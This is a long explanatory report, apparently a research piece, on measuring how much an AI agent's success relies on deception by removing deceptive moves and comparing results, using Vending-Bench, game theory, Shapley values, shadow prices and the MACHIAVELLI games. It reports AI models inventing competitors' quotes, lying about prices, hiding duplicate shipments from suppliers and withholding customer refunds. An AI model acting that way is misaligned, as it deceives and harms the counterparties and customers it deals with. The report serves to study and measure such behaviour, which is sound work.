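# Removing deceptive moves to measure how much an agent's success depends on deception

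## What removing deceptive moves is meant to measure

To measure how much an agent's success depends on deception, an evaluator can remove its means of misleading others, have it attempt the same task again, and compare the two results. The more the agent's performance drops, the more it depended on deception, and an agent that does about as well as before did not need it. The method draws on reinforcement learning, game theory, causal inference and persuasion research, and it applies to both simple game-playing programs and language models that bargain by email.

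In Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation built by Andon Labs, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email and keeps the machine stocked. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts towards the score. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached an average final balance of $11,182, the highest at the time. The model had also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic mixes findings from the solo runs behind that score with findings from a competitive version of the test, so it is unclear how many of the invented quotes contributed to the $11,182.

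No known run limited Opus 5 to honest negotiation, so we don't know how much it would have earned without its deceptive moves. We can't infer this from other models' scores either. Andon Labs has described how several models treated their suppliers, most fully in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the more honest models did not consistently earn more or less than the others.

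| Model | Conduct towards suppliers | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cited real prices | $7,524 |

The two models with a clean record earned the most and the least. They differ from the others in many ways besides honesty, and any of those differences could explain their earnings. Even neighbouring versions of one model can differ in more than honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs classes as a robotics test and which presumably involves no haggling with suppliers. A general drop in ability would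 explain both results.

A single successful lie also doesn't show how much an agent's success depends on deception. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda when it told a competing supplier that the current price was $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. The lie saved 35 cents a can only if an honest Opus 5.5 would have kept paying $1.35. It might instead have asked the new supplier for $1.00 without inventing a quote, settled at $1.15, or written to someone else. Andon Labs observes that the best models on the benchmark get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, and an honest buyer can do both. Measuring what the lie was worth therefore requires letting the agent try without it.

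### The experiment in four steps

An agent is anything that chooses moves in pursuit of a goal, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses them. Its action space is the set of moves open to it at a given point. For the vending agent, this includes tool calls, such as moving cans from storage to the machine, and every email it could write. An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what changes. This one removes part of the action space and keeps the task, the starting money and the simulated market the same.

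1. **Choose a measure of success.** In Vending-Bench this is the final bank balance. The choice matters because a lie can help on one measure and hurt on another: a false quote may raise this year's balance and cost the agent a supplier next year.
2. **Mark the deceptive moves.** The evaluator decides which moves count as deceptive, and in which circumstances. An email that quotes $1.00 is a lie if the agent knows that it pays $1.35, and a plain report if it pays $1.00.
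3. **Remove them.** The usual tool is a mask, a rule or classifier that blocks the marked moves before the agent can take them. Everything honest should stay available, including hard bargaining.
4. **Rerun and compare.** The agent repeats the task many times with and without the deceptive moves, and the evaluator compares the averages.

In the last step, the agent must have a chance to adapt. If the mask deletes the email with the false quote and the agent keeps waiting for a reply, its balance will fall mostly because no email was sent, rather than because it couldn't lie. This report uses "reliance on deception" to mean the success an agent loses when its deceptive moves are removed and it is free to look for the best honest substitute.

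Suppose honest runs of Opus 5 averaged $10,000. Its reliance on deception would then be $1,182, roughly a tenth of its score. Even a difference of that size would be hard to establish with the number of runs Andon Labs normally makes. Leaderboard scores are averages of about five runs, and the margin for Opus 5 is $2,094 either way, so a difference of a thousand dollars could easily come from luck with the weather, deliveries or suppliers.

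### What counts as a deceptive move

Every step after the first depends on a workable definition of deception. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) start from a philosophical account in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They turn this into three conditions: the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it.

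Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour, because the words are awkward to apply to a machine. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence another agent's decision if that influence was its reason for the move, meaning that it would have moved differently if the other agent had been going to make the same decision anyway.

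The main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which means defending when strong and retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. At one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that defends has deceived its opponent, and earns 2 points. If a weak signaller is forbidden to defend, it has to retreat, so the opponent attacks and the signaller gets only 1 point. The deception is therefore worth 1 point in each game where the signaller is weak, or 0.1 points per game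 on average. Defending is honest in nine games out of ten, so an evaluator who banned it outright would also punish the strong signaller.

The definition excludes two ways of misleading someone. In one example from Ward and colleagues, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiver ends up with a false belief. In another, a tennis umpire makes a wrong call in good faith. Neither is deception, because the submarine did not intend the false belief and the umpire shared it. Andon Labs makes a similar distinction in its own tests. Models often misremember prices, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. An evaluator who blocked honest mistakes along with lies could not tell which had changed the score.

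Ward and colleagues count a move as deception only if the target ends up with the false belief. But a mask has to remove a move before anyone knows whether the target will fall for it. Here, a deceptive move is therefore one meant to cause or maintain a belief that the agent itself takes to be false, whether or not it succeeds. This definition depends more on intention, and Ward and colleagues concede that intentions and beliefs may not be identifiable from behaviour. Access to a model's written reasoning helps, as it does for Andon Labs, but a model may not write its intentions down.

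Different forms of deception call for different kinds of removal. Fabrication means stating something false, like the invented soda price. Omission means withholding something true and relevant. On Vending-Bench, for example, Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A misleading truth, also called paltering, uses true statements to suggest something false. For example, a buyer who once bought a single case of soda at $1.00 a can in a clearance sale might tell a supplier, "I have bought this at $1.00." The statement is true, but the supplier will probably assume that $1.00 is the usual price.

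A mask that checks each figure against the agent's records could catch the invented price, but it would allow the clearance-sale remark. Omission leaves no message to block, so the evaluator can remove it only by making the agent disclose something, which adds a duty instead of deleting a move. If only fabrication is removed, an agent may shift to the other two forms, and the measured loss will then reflect only its reliance on fabrication. The forms also overlap. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of lying by AI customer-service agents, sorts 4,000 lies by five mechanisms and allows a lie to have more than one label. Sorting is even harder with free language, as a later section explains.

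Some manipulation involves no false belief. A buyer who sincerely threatens to leave a supplier applies pressure without deceiving anyone. Much of the misconduct on Vending-Bench is similarly open. For example, TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs. Refusing a refund is unfair to the customer, but the customer knows it was refused.

Whether to also remove moves that are objectionable but not deceptive, such as bullying or keeping other people's money, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the aim is to measure reliance on deception, these moves should stay, because otherwise the fall in the score would include their value as well as the value of lying. If the aim is to measure what the agent can earn by acceptable conduct in general, they should be removed too. There is also a case for running the experiment both ways,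 because an agent that can no longer lie to a supplier may start to threaten it instead, and its balance may hardly change. That agent relies little on deception, but only because it has another objectionable method available.

### Frequency, willingness and gain

It is easy to confuse how often an agent deceives, how willing it is to deceive, and how much it gains by deceiving. Most tests measure how often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, for instance, gives its agents a business incentive but no instruction to deceive, and counts their lies across eight service domains. The rates vary substantially between models and between domains, and the domains where the lies concentrate also differ from model to model. Such counts matter to anyone who might be lied to, but they do not show whether the agent gained anything by lying.

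Willingness concerns what it takes to make an agent deceive. To study it, an evaluator keeps the deceptive moves available and changes the reasons for using them, for example by relaxing a profit target, adding a penalty or altering the instructions. The customer-service study takes a similar approach when it compares agents that have only an incentive to deceive with agents that are ordered to. The same could be done with Vending-Bench. In one run, TechRepublic reports, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. An evaluator could add a penalty and see whether the model starts paying refunds. If it did, the evaluator would learn a lot about why the model had withheld them, but not how much a year of refunds costs. Similarly, an agent that stops lying once the pressure is off may have depended heavily on its lies under pressure, or may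 have gained almost nothing from them.

Removing the deceptive moves instead leaves the pressure at full strength. The agent may be as willing to deceive as before, but it no longer can. Any change in its results then reflects how much deception had helped it.

How often an agent deceives can be a poor guide to how much it could gain by deceiving. In the simulated marketplace of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low. An honest high-quality sale brings in $8 and costs $4, for a profit of $4. A fraudulent one costs only $2 to supply, for a profit of $6 if the buyer does not challenge it. If the seller has given a warranty and the buyer challenges successfully, the seller forfeits $8 and loses $2 overall. Fraud under warranty is therefore more profitable than honesty only if fewer than one such sale in four is successfully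 challenged. In markets that rely on reputation alone, deception is always the most profitable policy, and theory predicts that every seller will deceive from the first round. The paper therefore attributes any lower rate to how language models behave, since the incentives cannot explain it. Sellers that rarely deceived in these markets would score low on frequency even though they could gain a lot by deceiving.

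The marketplace also shows that an agent's gain depends on whether others check its claims, so gain is not a fixed trait of the agent. The same lie earns $2 more than honesty when nobody checks and $6 less when a challenge succeeds. Opus 5.5 profited from its invented soda price because the simulated supplier believed it. The lie would have gained nothing if the supplier had asked for an invoice.

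Evaluators have several practical reasons to want this number, one of which is that a benchmark score earned with deception doesn't show how well an agent performs when it isn't allowed to lie. TechRepublic recommends that companies forbid their agents to make false claims to counterparties. A company that follows this advice can't tell from the leaderboard how well the agent that earned $11,182 would do if it had to buy sodas honestly. Two models could even swap ranks under that rule.

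Reliance on deception also matters for training, because rewarding a model for profit pushes it towards lying if its reliance is high. Every rule against lying then lowers its performance, and someone will be tempted to recover the loss. When reliance is low, a developer can require honesty with little loss of performance. Low reliance does not excuse the lies, which mislead suppliers just as much when they earn nothing.

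## How the value of a deceptive option is calculated

To calculate reliance on deception, write A for the full set of moves open to the agent, D for the deceptive moves in that set, and A∖D for what remains without them. V is the best expected success an agent can reach with a given set of moves, averaged over luck and over the people it happens to meet. Then:

**reliance on deception = V(A) − V(A∖D)**

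In an invented example, an AI agent has one chance to sell a used van that needed an engine repair last year. It can make an honest pitch that mentions the repair. It can lie and say the engine has never given trouble. It can say the van passed its inspection last month, which is true but misleading because the inspection did not cover the engine. Or it can say nothing, and the customer may buy the van anyway.

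| Move | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|
| Lie | 80% |
| Misleading truth | 74% |
| Honest pitch | 50% |
| Silence | 10% |

With every move available, the agent does best by lying, so V(A) is 80%. Without the lie and the misleading truth, its best move is the honest pitch, and V(A∖D) is 50%. Its reliance on deception is therefore 30 percentage points. If an evaluator removes only the lie, the agent switches to the misleading truth and loses 6 points. If the evaluator removes only the misleading truth, the agent loses nothing, because it would still lie.

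### Why the loss cannot be negative

An agent with the full set of moves A can follow any policy available under A∖D by ignoring the deceptive moves, so V(A) is at least as large as V(A∖D) and reliance is never negative.

The argument assumes that the agent finds its best policy. Suppose an agent keeps telling lies that succeed 40% of the time when its honest pitch would succeed 50% of the time. Banning the lies would raise its success rate by 10 percentage points, so a naive calculation would give a reliance of −10. The option to lie would not have hurt a better agent, which would have used the honest pitch anyway. The argument also assumes a fixed environment, in which customers behave the same whether or not the agent can lie. Customers who learn of a ban may trust the agent more, as a later section discusses.

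Evaluators can't observe V directly. An experiment measures the success of the best policy found, and a better one may exist. If the search for honest policies is too short, the honest result comes out too low and reliance on deception looks too high. Too short a search with the full set of moves makes reliance look too low. The evaluator should therefore put the same effort into both searches. The best policy from each should then be scored again on new runs, because if a policy came first out of fifty partly through luck, its original score overstates how well it performs.

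Thirty points mean more to an agent that sells to 35% of customers than to one that sells to 95%. To compare agents or tasks, an evaluator can express reliance as a share of what the agent achieves beyond doing nothing:

**share = (V(A) − V(A∖D)) / (V(A) − V₀)**

V₀ is the success of an agent that does nothing, here 10%. Subtracting it from the van seller's 80% leaves 70, so the seller's share is 30/70, or 43%. Dividing by 80 would give 37.5% and would credit the agent with sales that it makes by staying silent. As long as doing nothing counts as honest, the share lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when no honest move beats doing nothing. If the law required sellers to disclose repairs, silence would be deception by omission, and the evaluator would need another baseline.

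The share can also exaggerate how much an agent depends on deception. An agent that wins 12% of the time when it can lie and 11% when it can't, against a baseline of 10%, has a share of 50% but a reliance of one percentage point. Reports should therefore include both figures.

### Frozen and re-optimised removal

The formula compares the best policy before the removal with the best policy after it. In a re-optimised removal, the evaluator blocks the deceptive moves and lets the agent search for a new policy, whereas in a frozen-policy removal the evaluator blocks them but keeps the old policy.

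Suppose the van seller's policy is simply "lie", and it falls silent whenever the mask blocks its message. Its success drops from 80% to 10%, a loss of 70 points. Writing F for the frozen agent's success, the loss splits into two parts:

**V(A) − F = [V(A) − V(A∖D)] + [V(A∖D) − F]**

**70 = 30 + 40**

Only 30 of the 70 points lost are due to the agent's reliance on deception. The agent loses the other 40 because it stays silent when it could have made an honest pitch. The distortion is worse if the evaluator blocks only the lie. The frozen agent still stays silent and loses 70 points, while an agent that adapted would lose only 6.

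Errors of this size also occur in research on neural networks. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label each position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of genome. Some of their layers let each position use information from a wider part of the sequence. Tian deleted those layers from trained networks, and also trained networks without them from scratch. On simulated genomes, the loss of accuracy appeared 8.3 times as large with deletion as with retraining, and on real human genomes it appeared 16.1 times as large. Deleting the layers also removed part of a second route through which the network gathered information from the whole sequence, and a network trained without the layers could rebuild that route elsewhere. In networks without the second route, deletion and retraining gave nearly the same loss of accuracy.

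The mask in the van example has a similar flaw, because it takes away the agent's turn to speak as well as blocking the lie. A better mask would tell the agent that the message was not sent and let it write another. How misleading the results from a frozen policy are depends on such details, so two evaluators with the same agent and the same list of forbidden moves could report very different losses.

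Frozen-policy removal is still useful because it measures the loss a company would see if it switched on a lie filter for an agent that cannot learn. A language model can also be allowed to adapt to varying degrees, short of a full search for a new policy. The evaluator can tell the model which moves are unavailable and let it replan, give it practice attempts, or retrain it. Each allows a wider search for honest policies, and the estimated reliance on deception should fall or stay the same as the search widens.

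### Substitutes and the Shapley value

Removing the lie lowers the agent's score by 6 points and removing the misleading truth doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 30. The two moves are substitutes, so each is worth less when the other is available. An evaluator who removed them one at a time and added the losses would conclude that the agent's reliance on deception was only 6 points.

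Researchers who delete parts of a neural network run into the same problem, because other parts often compensate for the missing one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) raises the question of whether a part was irrelevant, or important but replaceable, if the network fully compensates for its removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with this by removing one set of parts and then testing which of the others have become important. In the van seller example, this means removing the lie and then the misleading truth. The second removal causes a loss of 24 points, although the misleading truth seemed worthless while the lie was available.

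Agents compensate for a removed option differently from how networks compensate for a deleted signal. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the compensating parts of a network already counteract the signal at a fixed strength before anyone deletes it, and the deletion only leaves them unopposed. An agent has to find a substitute for the deceptive option, so how much it recovers depends on how long the evaluator lets it search.

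The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 30 points between the two deceptive moves. These moves are added to the honest ones one at a time, in every possible order. Each move's share is the average amount by which adding it raises the best attainable success.

| Order of adding | Lie adds | Misleading truth adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lie first | 30 | 0 |
| Misleading truth first | 6 | 24 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

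Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division meets four conditions, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) restates. The shares must add up to the total. Moves that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a move that never contributes must get nothing. If the evaluator adds the scores from two tasks, each move's share of the combined score must equal the sum of its shares in the separate tasks.

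A Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing a particular move. The misleading truth gets 12 points, yet blocking it while the lie is still available would not reduce the agent's sales. The 6-point loss is the relevant figure for deciding whether to build a filter for lies alone, because it measures the filter's effect on sales. The Shapley value is more useful for describing how the agent's deceptive advantage is divided among different kinds of move. It does not show how much the moves overlap, so the overlap should be reported separately. Added separately to the honest moves, the lie brings 30 points and the misleading truth brings 24. Together they bring 30, so they overlap by 24.

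The honest moves should stay in place throughout the calculation. If the evaluator started from silence alone and treated the honest pitch as another move to be added, the lie would get about 31 points and the misleading truth about 25, so deception would get 56 or 57 points in total instead of 30. The total would be higher because, in some orders, the agent would get the lie before it had any honest way to sell, and deception would be credited with sales the agent could have made honestly.

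Two existing methods come close to what an evaluator would need. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, calculates Shapley values for the tools of a language-model agent, such as a calculator or a stock-price lookup, by running the agent with different subsets of them. The number of subsets doubles with each tool, so eight tools would require 256 runs for a single prompt. Horovicz tests a random sample of subsets instead, which takes about 130 runs. But AgentSHAP scores a run by how closely the agent's answer resembles the one it gives with all its tools. An honest pitch that sold the van just as well would score lower because it would read differently, so an evaluator of deception would have to score sales instead. *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures success by total reward and computes a new optimal policy for the available actions. This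 corresponds to re-optimised removal, but repeating the optimisation for every subset soon requires a lot of computation.

### Option value: rare lies that decide hard cases

So far, the van seller has had to choose its pitch without knowing anything about the customer. Now suppose that one customer in five asks whether the engine has ever needed a repair, and the seller hears the question before choosing. A misleading truth rarely satisfies someone who has asked directly. With everyone else, it works better than the lie, which sounds too good to be true. Each pitch's average result across all customers is the same as before.

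| Move | Customer asks (1 in 5) | Customer does not ask (4 in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Misleading truth | 30% | 85% | 74% |
| Honest pitch | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Silence | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The best policy is now to lie to the customers who ask and tell the rest the misleading truth, which sells the van 88% of the time. Without the lie, the agent sells it 74% of the time. The lie is therefore worth 14 points, more than twice as much as before, although the agent now tells it to only a fifth of its customers. The misleading truth is worth 8 points, whereas before it added nothing when the lie was also available. Removing both options lowers the sales rate by 38 points.

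Economists found this effect in decisions that cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Because development rules out preservation later, waiting keeps both choices open until more is known. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

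An evaluator who uses only average success rates makes a similar mistake. In the van example, the averages suggest that the lie is worth 6 points and the misleading truth is worth nothing. Both figures are too low if the agent can tell its customers apart.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies choices between sets of options more generally, where a person picks a set now and one option from it later. Kreps assumes that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and allows two sets combined to be better than either one alone. Someone with such preferences acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The van seller's tastes are fixed, but it doesn't know which customer will come next. It sells 80% of the time when it can use the lie but not the misleading truth, 74% when it can use the misleading truth but not the lie, and 88% when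 it can use both.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found a limit on how much this flexibility can add. For an all-or-nothing choice, the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described cannot exceed the value of the information. The van example reaches this limit. Knowing whether the customer asks raises the agent's best result by 8 points, from 80% to 88%, and increases the loss from removing the lie by the same amount, from 6 points to 14. If an agent learns little about its targets before choosing a move, its lies will therefore have little option value.

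Economists use the term "option value" for more than one quantity. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning, given that one has kept the option, from the net value of keeping it. In the van example, the 8 points that come from knowing the customer resemble the value of learning. A removal experiment measures the full 14 points, which are closer to the net value.

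Option value widens the gap between how often an agent deceives and how much it gains from deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of AI agents that compete for contracts, measures deception in three ways: the share of sessions with at least one falsehood, the number of deceptive claims per session, and the share of conversational turns that contain deception. The van seller lies in 20% of its sessions. If each session has ten turns and the lie takes up one, only 2% of turns contain a lie, but removing the lies would reduce the seller's success by 14 points.

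When the evaluator counts by session, a move's value is limited by the share of sessions in which the agent uses it. A move used in one session in five cannot be worth more than 20 points, because it changes nothing in the other four. The share of turns or messages within a session sets no such limit. On Vending-Bench, one false quote among hundreds of emails could set the price of soda for the rest of the year.

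### The shadow price of deception

Banning deception sets the agent's limit at zero. An evaluator could instead allow some deception and measure how the agent's success changes as the limit rises.

The usual model for this is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through a series of situations, collects rewards, and has to keep one or more costs within set limits. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), a paper on making reasoning models less deceptive, sets out such a process. For the van seller, the reward is a sale, each deceived customer costs one unit, and the budget b is the average share of customers that the agent may deceive. The evaluator then looks for V(b), the best success the agent can achieve within the budget.

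An agent with a small budget uses it where it gains most. Deceiving a customer who asks about the engine raises the chance of a sale from 10% to 100%, a gain of 90 percentage points. Deceiving one who doesn't ask raises it from 60% to 85%, a gain of 25. The agent therefore starts with the customers who ask.

| Customers the agent may deceive | Best success | Gain per unit of extra budget |
|---|---|---|
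| None | 50% | 90 points |
| Up to 20% | rises to 68% | 90 points |
| From 20% to 100% | rises to 88% | 25 points |

The last column is the shadow price, the success gained per unit of extra deception allowed. At a shadow price of 90, allowing the agent to deceive one more customer in every hundred adds 0.9 points. Summing the shadow price over the whole budget gives the agent's full reliance, 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 25 = 38 points. Reliance is therefore the total success gained from being allowed to deceive, and the shadow price shows where in the budget extra deception adds the most.

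*CLAUSE* (2025) uses the same quantity for a team of AI agents that answer questions by searching a network of linked facts. The team has limits on the size of its search, the number of steps and the amount of text it may read. The shadow price of a step is the average number of extra correct answers that one more step would bring.

In problems of this kind, the success gained by allowing slightly more deception never increases as the limit on deception rises. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* by mixing policies. If one policy deceives nobody and another deceives 40% of customers, some mixture of the two deceives 20% and has a success rate halfway between theirs. The best policy with a 20% limit must do at least as well as that mixture. A graph of the best success rate against the limit can therefore get flatter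 as the limit rises, but never steeper.

Paternain and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a limit on a cost can be replaced with a fine for each unit of that cost without changing the best value. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had shown this for a related class of problems. If the van seller were fined 60 points of success for each customer it deceived, it would still deceive those who ask, because each of those lies gains it 90 points, and it would be honest with the rest. At a fine above 90, it would stop deceiving anyone. For an agent that optimises perfectly, raising the fine until the deception stops would therefore show how much each lie gained it. A language model may instead ignore a fine it could have avoided, or refuse to lie however much it would gain, and its response would then reflect its willingness to deceive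 as well as its gain.

The shadow price can also change abruptly. At a budget of exactly 20%, the agent would lose 90 points per unit if the budget were lowered slightly, but gain only 25 per unit if it were raised. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that the shadow price is not unique at budgets like this one, and that a penalty which enforces the limit gives only an upper bound on it. For example, the 60-point penalty holds the agent at 20%, but extra permission would be worth less than half as much.

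The theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover a complete ban, because it requires some policy that stays strictly within the limit, and no policy can deceive fewer than zero customers. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) makes the same assumption when it analyses how the best reward changes with the budget. An evaluator can get round this by estimating how fast the best reward rises with the budget when the budget is small but positive. That rate also shows how much an imperfect mask would change the measured reliance. If the van seller could still deceive 5% of its customers, and chose those who ask, it would gain 4.5 points, and its measured reliance would be 33.5 instead of 38.

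### How many runs the comparison needs

Each success rate is an average over a limited number of runs, so two arms of an experiment, one with the deceptive moves and one without, will differ by chance even if the moves are worthless. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a real difference. For two independent arms, it comes to:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (variance of arm 1 + variance of arm 2) / gap²**

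The z terms reflect how much error the evaluator will accept. They are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The variance of a win-or-lose result is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. To distinguish a 60% win rate from a 50% one, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10², or about 385 runs per arm. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, gives 389.

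Smaller losses take many more runs to detect. In the original van example, about 36 runs per arm would be enough to detect the 30-point loss from removing both deceptive moves, but detecting the 6-point loss from removing the lie alone would take about 770.

A loss of zero is even harder to establish, because no number of runs can prove it. Suppose the evaluator finds that the agent sells 80% of the time both with and without the misleading truth available. With 385 runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points either way. The result would rule out a large loss, but could hardly rule out one as small as the loss from removing the lie. Shapley values require more runs, since they need a result for every combination of deceptive moves. Separating fabrication, omission and misleading truths takes eight versions of the agent's action space, or 3,080 runs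 at 385 each.

Giving both arms the same customers makes the comparison more precise, because matching results customer by customer removes much of the variation between easy and hard customers. In one of Miller's examples, the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so by Miller's formula pairing halves the variance of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of a paired difference is close to the variance of one model's score. If that held for the van seller, telling 60% from 50% would take about 196 runs per arm instead of 385. But Wang's rule comes from sets of separate questions and tasks, and long negotiations may behave differently.

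Repeating each customer several times also helps. Wang found that models' scores usually vary more from differences in a model's answers to the same question than from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeats reduces the variation between answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap is about 13 points with one answer per question, and it shrinks by nearly half with ten.

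Repeated runs cannot replace new customers, however, because runs that share a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was about three times the naive one. Re-optimised removal can create the same problem through training. If an evaluator retrains one honest agent and plays 385 games with it, the evaluator measures that agent's success precisely, but another round of training might have produced a better or worse honest policy. To learn how much success honest training can recover, the evaluator has to retrain several agents and treat each agent's games as one group.

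## Removing moves from a fixed menu

Removing deceptive moves is simplest when an agent picks each move from a list and someone has already labelled the deceptive ones. The evaluator doesn't have to work out what a sentence implies, and can remove a labelled move with a few lines of code. But the evaluator can remove moves in several ways, which can produce very different scores for the same agent.

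### Masks, penalties, blending and retraining

Many game-playing agents estimate how much success each available move will lead to. This estimate is called the move's Q-value, and the agent usually picks the move with the highest Q-value. Before the van seller knows anything about the customer, its Q-values are 80 for the lie, 74 for the misleading truth, 50 for the honest pitch and 10 for silence.

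A hard mask deletes the lie and the misleading truth before the agent chooses, which leaves the honest pitch as its best move.

A penalty leaves every move on the menu and subtracts a fixed amount from the Q-value of each deceptive one. Like the fine described earlier, it stops the seller from lying only if it is larger than the lie's advantage over honesty. That advantage is 30 points here, but the evaluator doesn't know this in advance.

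Blending combines the agent's move probabilities with a second set based on a classifier, a model trained to recognise deceptive moves. The evaluator turns the classifier's scores into probabilities that favour honest-looking moves. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how often the move is drawn from these probabilities instead of the agent's own. Suppose the classifier-based probabilities are zero for both deceptive moves and equal for the honest pitch and silence, since both are honest. At α = 0.5, the seller lies half the time, makes the honest pitch a quarter of the time and otherwise says nothing, which gives a success rate of 55%. At α = 1, it never deceives anyone but succeeds only 30% of the time. An honest seller could reach 50% by always making the pitch, but the classifier's scores don't reflect which honest move is more likely to sell the van.

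With retraining, the agent learns while the restriction is in force. For a single pitch, this gives the same result as a hard mask, because the seller's estimates for its honest moves were already right. Retraining matters when an earlier choice depends on which moves will be available later. Suppose the seller can visit one of two customers and knows that only the first will ask about the engine. With every move available, it expects to sell to the first 100% of the time by lying and to the second 85% of the time with the misleading truth, so it visits the first. If the evaluator adds a mask after training, the seller still visits the first customer, because it learned the Q-value for that choice when it could still lie. Its honest pitch works there 10% of the time. A seller trained under the mask learns to visit the second customer, where honesty works 60% of the time. The measured loss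 is 90 percentage points without retraining and 40 with it.

### The MACHIAVELLI games

The best-known set of labelled menus is MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure text games, with more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each scene, the player reads a passage and picks from a list of actions. Annotations record the points on offer and 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing, spying and deception. The deception label covers lying, misleading and deceiving others, including white lies, lying by omission, impersonation and fraud. A mask requires a label that depends on what the player does rather than on whether anyone is fooled, and the deception label meets this requirement.

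A choice in these games always leads to the same next scene, so *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) labels each choice with the annotations of the scene it leads to. A mask could use the same method to delete choices whose next scene is annotated as deceptive.

Removing deceptive moves can block progress in a game even when every move is labelled correctly. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some scenes every option involves a violation, and in others the player has to commit one to progress. If a mask removes every option, the evaluator must end the game, allow the least deceptive option or add a way to decline. Ending the game would overstate the agent's reliance on deception, because the agent would also lose every point it could have earned honestly afterwards.

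The games also tend to offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. Mujtaba and colleagues found that deception and killing were negatively correlated when they steered agents towards or away from particular violations. An agent that can no longer deceive a guard may therefore kill the guard instead, just as a vending agent that can't lie may turn to threats.

### What happened when researchers steered the agents

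Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of the games and trained an agent on each for 50,000 steps, rewarding only points. They then blended each trained agent with classifiers for particular violations, one violation at a time, without further training. For comparison, they included an agent with what Pan and colleagues call an "artificial conscience". Its training penalizes the Q-values of moves that a classifier flags as immoral, power-seeking or harmful to others' well-being.

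The table gives points as a percentage of those available in each game. The deception index counts deceptive acts, scaled so that random play scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Deception index |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.67 | 141.78 |
| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 92.47 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 78.91 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 64.56 |
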